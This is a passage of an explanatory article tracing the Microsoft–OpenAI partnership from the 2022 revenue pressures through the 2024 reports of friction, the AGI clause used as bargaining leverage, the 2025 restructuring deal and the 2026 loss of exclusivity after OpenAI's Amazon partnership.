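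At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that after the $10 billion deal OpenAI gave up its commitment to safety and to sharing its work openly, and "enriched investors and insiders", according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk lost the case.

### The revenue target and the text messages

The exhibits show that OpenAI was under commercial pressure before the deal. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach that goal to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. GeekWire reported that OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business with large companies.

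Murati wrote her notes at the time, so they are good evidence of what Altman told his staff. They are weaker evidence of what Microsoft demanded, because a chief executive who wants staff to sell more has a reason to make an investor's condition sound strict. OpenAI also seems to have missed the target. Mathews and Kahn's sources put its 2022 revenue at about $35 million. That figure and the target may not measure the same thing, but if they do, Microsoft went ahead with the full $10 billion after OpenAI had earned about a third of what Microsoft supposedly required.

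In mid-January 2023, around the time of Metz and Weise's first article, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start selling subscriptions to ChatGPT. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month. He said the only real reason to hurry was that "we are just so out of capacity", and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that "sooner is best".

Two weeks later Nadella asked how many subscribers had signed up. There were none yet, because legal issues had delayed the launch. Altman told him ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most it could handle, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The subscription, ChatGPT Plus, went on sale on 1 February at $20 a month.

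In the quoted messages, Altman already planned to charge for ChatGPT and asked for Nadella's view, which is milder than GeekWire's reading that Microsoft was pushing OpenAI to make money from it. Still, Altman was offering the head of his main investor a say in when a product went on sale. The messages also explain the deal more concretely than either company's announcement did. OpenAI had far more users than its computers could serve, and under its contract only Microsoft could supply more computers.

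## What did Metz and his colleagues report in 2024, and what happened next?

In October 2024, Metz wrote again about OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers in *Microsoft and OpenAI's Close Partnership Shows Signs of Fraying*, with fellow New York Times technology reporters Mike Isaac and Erin Griffith. The description below comes from other outlets' summaries and quotations of the article.

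Altman had once called the partnership "the best bromance in tech". In 2024, Metz, Isaac and Griffith reported that each company was trying to depend less on the other.

### Second thoughts after Altman's removal

In 2023, Altman was negotiating for billions more from Microsoft, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI of the Times article. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, and Microsoft reconsidered. "Over the next few months, Microsoft wouldn't budge", the Times wrote, as quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *The OpenAI-Microsoft "Bromance" Is Turning Sour*. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024 and kept asking for money and computing power.

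Nadella heard of the dismissal from third parties and was furious, according to Pastor's summary in *Trouble in Partnership Paradise*. Nadella's testimony in May 2026 largely supports this. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he told the jury he had no warning and thought the board should have called its "largest investor and strategic partner". He could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons. He feared that OpenAI's staff would leave en masse, and tried to hire Altman and Brockman so that they would not go to Google or to Musk. As a defendant, Microsoft had an interest in showing that it did not control OpenAI, but Nadella had also complained in public during the crisis, when he said in a podcast interview that Microsoft would never let itself be surprised like that again.

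But Nadella had worried about depending on OpenAI before the crisis. In April 2022 he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reported from the trial. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry. Altman's removal probably gave Nadella a strong reason to act on that worry.

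Microsoft still invested in the $6.6 billion round that OpenAI closed in October 2024, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. If press reports that Microsoft invested $750 million are right, it provided about 11% of the money, a far smaller share than in 2019.

### Oracle and the price of computing

OpenAI spent much of 2024 trying to get more computing power from Microsoft at a lower price. It won two concessions, according to Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*, which quotes the Times article at the greatest length. In June, Microsoft made an exception to its exclusive contract so that OpenAI could sign a roughly $10 billion deal with Oracle, another cloud company. In the weeks before the Times article appeared, Microsoft also agreed to charge OpenAI less under a future contract, though the reporters could not establish the exact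 terms.

OpenAI's deal with Oracle was a limited break from Microsoft. OpenAI had needed Microsoft's permission, and Microsoft provided the software that ran Oracle's machines.

Some OpenAI employees remained unhappy. They felt Microsoft was not supplying enough computing power and would be to blame if another company reached AGI first. Paul Roetzer, founder of Marketing AI Institute, thought OpenAI suspected Microsoft of deliberately going slowly while building competing products.

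A shortage explains the facts better than the idea that Microsoft was deliberately withholding chips from OpenAI, since Microsoft then probably wouldn't have let OpenAI buy $10 billion worth of computing from a rival. A year later, the technology analyst Zeus Kerravala said that Microsoft had been "struggling to meet" its role as exclusive supplier (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*).

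### Suleyman and the downloaded software

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, from the start-up Inflection AI to run a new division called Microsoft AI. Microsoft paid at least $650 million in a deal that also gave it most of Inflection's staff and rights to its technology. Inflection competed with OpenAI, and the new division started building models that might one day replace OpenAI's in Microsoft's products. The Times reported that Altman and others at OpenAI were "angered that Mr. Suleyman is at Microsoft".

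Metz and his colleagues reported that Suleyman had yelled at an OpenAI employee on a video call because he thought OpenAI was too slow in handing over new technology. They also reported that Microsoft engineers had downloaded important OpenAI software without following the procedure the companies had agreed on. Some Microsoft engineers worked inside OpenAI's San Francisco offices on Microsoft-issued laptops, which also caused friction.

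The downloads probably mattered more than the shouting. Microsoft had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the quarrel seems to have been about procedure, and none of the summaries includes an accusation of theft against Microsoft. The procedure still mattered to OpenAI because Microsoft was receiving OpenAI's software and now employed a former rival to build competing models.

GeekWire reported that Sébastien Bubeck, one of Microsoft's leading AI researchers, left for OpenAI that same week. OpenAI had also opened an office in Bellevue, Washington, close to Microsoft's headquarters and many of its engineers.

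### Nineteen sources and one comment

Pastor counted 19 unnamed sources for the article, whereas the $10 billion figure in January 2023 had come from one person. Microsoft did not comment, and Altman spoke optimistically to the Times about the companies' future together.

The article's most important claim, about how OpenAI's executives saw the AGI clause, came from one person familiar with the company's negotiations. One person also described the cut in computing prices, and two people described the video call.

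Most of the complaints in the summaries are OpenAI's about Microsoft, which suggests that more of the sources who spoke freely were on OpenAI's side. OpenAI was renegotiating its contract at the time and stood to gain from appearing to have grievances and other options. That doesn't make the claims false, but it is a reason to consider what Microsoft left unsaid. Its executives may well have had complaints that never reached the article.

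The Wall Street Journal reported the same night that the two companies were negotiating how large a stake Microsoft would have once OpenAI became an ordinary for-profit business. Microsoft had invested about $13.75 billion by then, according to Confino's (2024) summary, *Microsoft and OpenAI are haggling over the tech giant’s stake*. Data Center Dynamics wrote that Microsoft had hired the bank Morgan Stanley and OpenAI had hired Goldman Sachs. The companies were also discussing what governance rights Microsoft would get, and a large stake risked attracting antitrust regulators.

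The Journal had reported the issue that would hold up the companies for the next year, and OpenAI would later bargain with the term that the Times had reported.

### From safeguard to bargaining tool

According to the Times, the AGI clause was meant to stop a company like Microsoft from misusing a very powerful machine. The article added that "today, OpenAI executives see it as a path to a better contract". OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI, so OpenAI could threaten, at least implicitly, to declare it.

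Goldman (2024) had already described the clause that May in a Fortune article, *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?*, using wording that OpenAI had published. Once the board decided that OpenAI had attained AGI, the system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Goldman also covered Suleyman's hiring and reports of a large Microsoft model called MAI-1, and concluded that Microsoft was hedging its bets. Metz and his colleagues further reported that people at OpenAI saw a use for the clause in a negotiation already under way.

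Roetzer overstated the clause. He told his listeners that AGI would void the whole contract, not just Microsoft's rights to the AGI system, which made the clause OpenAI's "trump card". He also suggested that AGI might be announced "just because OpenAI wants out of their contract".

None of the summaries mentions the profit-based trigger added in 2023, which gave OpenAI less leverage because Microsoft had a say over it.

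Later reporting supports the single source. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering dropping the clause, and Windows Central thought the aim was to secure more investment from Microsoft. OpenAI could trade the clause for money only if Microsoft saw the clause as a real threat.

### The Times's lawsuit against both companies

The New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft when Metz, Isaac and Griffith were writing about them. Its copyright suit, filed on 27 December 2023, alleged that the companies had used its articles unlawfully to build AI products. The companies' defence is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. They argue that a model learns from articles and does not reproduce them.

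The case is still undecided. In March 2025 Judge Sidney Stein rejected most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss it, according to Axios' *NYT case against OpenAI and Microsoft can advance* (2025). The courts then combined it with about a dozen similar suits in Manhattan. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked Stein to rule without a trial, and the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). If he sends any of the case to trial, the trial could take place in 2027.

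OpenAI says the lawsuit has affected the Times's journalism. On a web page titled *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, it complains that the paper turned its coverage "into a platform for its legal arguments". Its examples are the sentences, often in the middle of a story, that tell readers the Times is suing. OpenAI accepts that such disclosures are common but objects to their prominence. It also accuses the paper of barely covering two 2025 rulings in which judges found that training AI models was fair use.

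Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the page is a statement by a party to the case. The first complaint is weak, since a newspaper that is suing the subject of a story should disclose the lawsuit where readers will see it. The second would be more serious if true, because readers cannot easily notice a story that a paper played down. OpenAI does not mention the October 2024 article in either complaint, and Altman was willing to comment for that article ten months after the Times sued his company.

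The lawsuit comes close to Metz's subject on one point. Whitford (2026) reports in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* that the Times and a group of regional newspapers wanted to allege that Microsoft was more deeply involved in training OpenAI's models. Stein refused in August 2026 because they had asked too late. Evidence that the companies worked closely together would help that argument, so an article about them drifting apart does little for it.

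### A year of bargaining

The companies started formal talks about OpenAI's new structure the month the article appeared. By December 2024 they were discussing Microsoft's stake, whether Microsoft would remain OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, and how long it would keep its rights to OpenAI's technology, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs For-Profit Move Amid Talks With Microsoft*, which summarised a report in The Information.

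Microsoft had leverage too, because it could veto any restructuring. The Decoder, again citing The Information's reporting, wrote that by June 2025 Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. There were also rumours that OpenAI might accuse Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour.

This veto is the main thing missing from the summaries of the Times article, so they make OpenAI's bargaining position look stronger than it was. OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI, but it would have had to defend that claim in public and probably in court, while Microsoft only had to withhold its consent. Delay was expensive for OpenAI because investors had made part of their funding conditional on the restructuring.

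The two sides settled on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) published the main terms:

- If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run to 2032 and would cover models built after AGI.
- OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services.
- Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, meaning its right to be offered OpenAI's computing business before anyone else.
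- Microsoft would hold about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

OpenAI's board could therefore no longer trigger the clause alone, a power its executives had reportedly hoped to use. Nolan called the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely because of one impressive model. In return, OpenAI could restructure and buy computers wherever it liked. It's impossible to say how much the clause helped OpenAI get these terms, because the veto, the chip shortage and the equity talks were all part of the same bargain.

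OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, 25 times as much as it had agreed to spend with Oracle, so it was still willing to rely on Microsoft's cloud. The 2024 quarrel over computing arose because OpenAI wanted far more computing power than one supplier could give it.

### Amazon and the end of exclusivity

The new contract held for six months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud rival. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that nothing had changed, including the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. Azure would remain the only cloud for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which the service keeps no memory between requests. By implication, Amazon could offer services that do keep a memory. The companies said their agreements had "always contemplated" collaborations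 of this kind.

In private, Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about what the contract allowed. Semafor reported that by March, Microsoft was threatening to sue because it believed OpenAI was looking for loopholes in the exclusivity terms. According to The Information, Nadella and Altman met several times to settle the matter. As in October 2024, the reporters' unnamed sources described the relationship more accurately than the companies did in public.

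Semafor asked why Microsoft did not take a cut of OpenAI's sales through Amazon. According to the joint statement, it already did, because the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's deals with other cloud companies. But Microsoft stood to lose customers, who could now get OpenAI's models without renting anything else from Azure.

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models but remained OpenAI's main cloud provider, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). In exchange, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The new agreement also changed most of the terms that had depended on AGI (OpenAI, 2026).

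| Term | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or to 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

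Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and noted that The Verge, a technology news site, had reached the same conclusion. Siegler, who writes the technology site Spyglass, also read the deal as removing the clause. They are right about the money and the licence, which no longer depend on anyone's judgement about AGI. It is less certain that the term in the last row of the table is gone. Unless the companies changed it without announcing it, a finding of AGI before 2030 would still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's unpublished research methods. That would matter to a company building its own models, but Microsoft would lose far less than it once could have under the clause.

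Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, reported in June that Microsoft was using its own advanced models to rely less on OpenAI, the aim that Metz and his colleagues had described in 2024. Microsoft still has a lot to lose if the relationship fails, because OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of its revenue in the quarter to September 2026, as Bishop reported.
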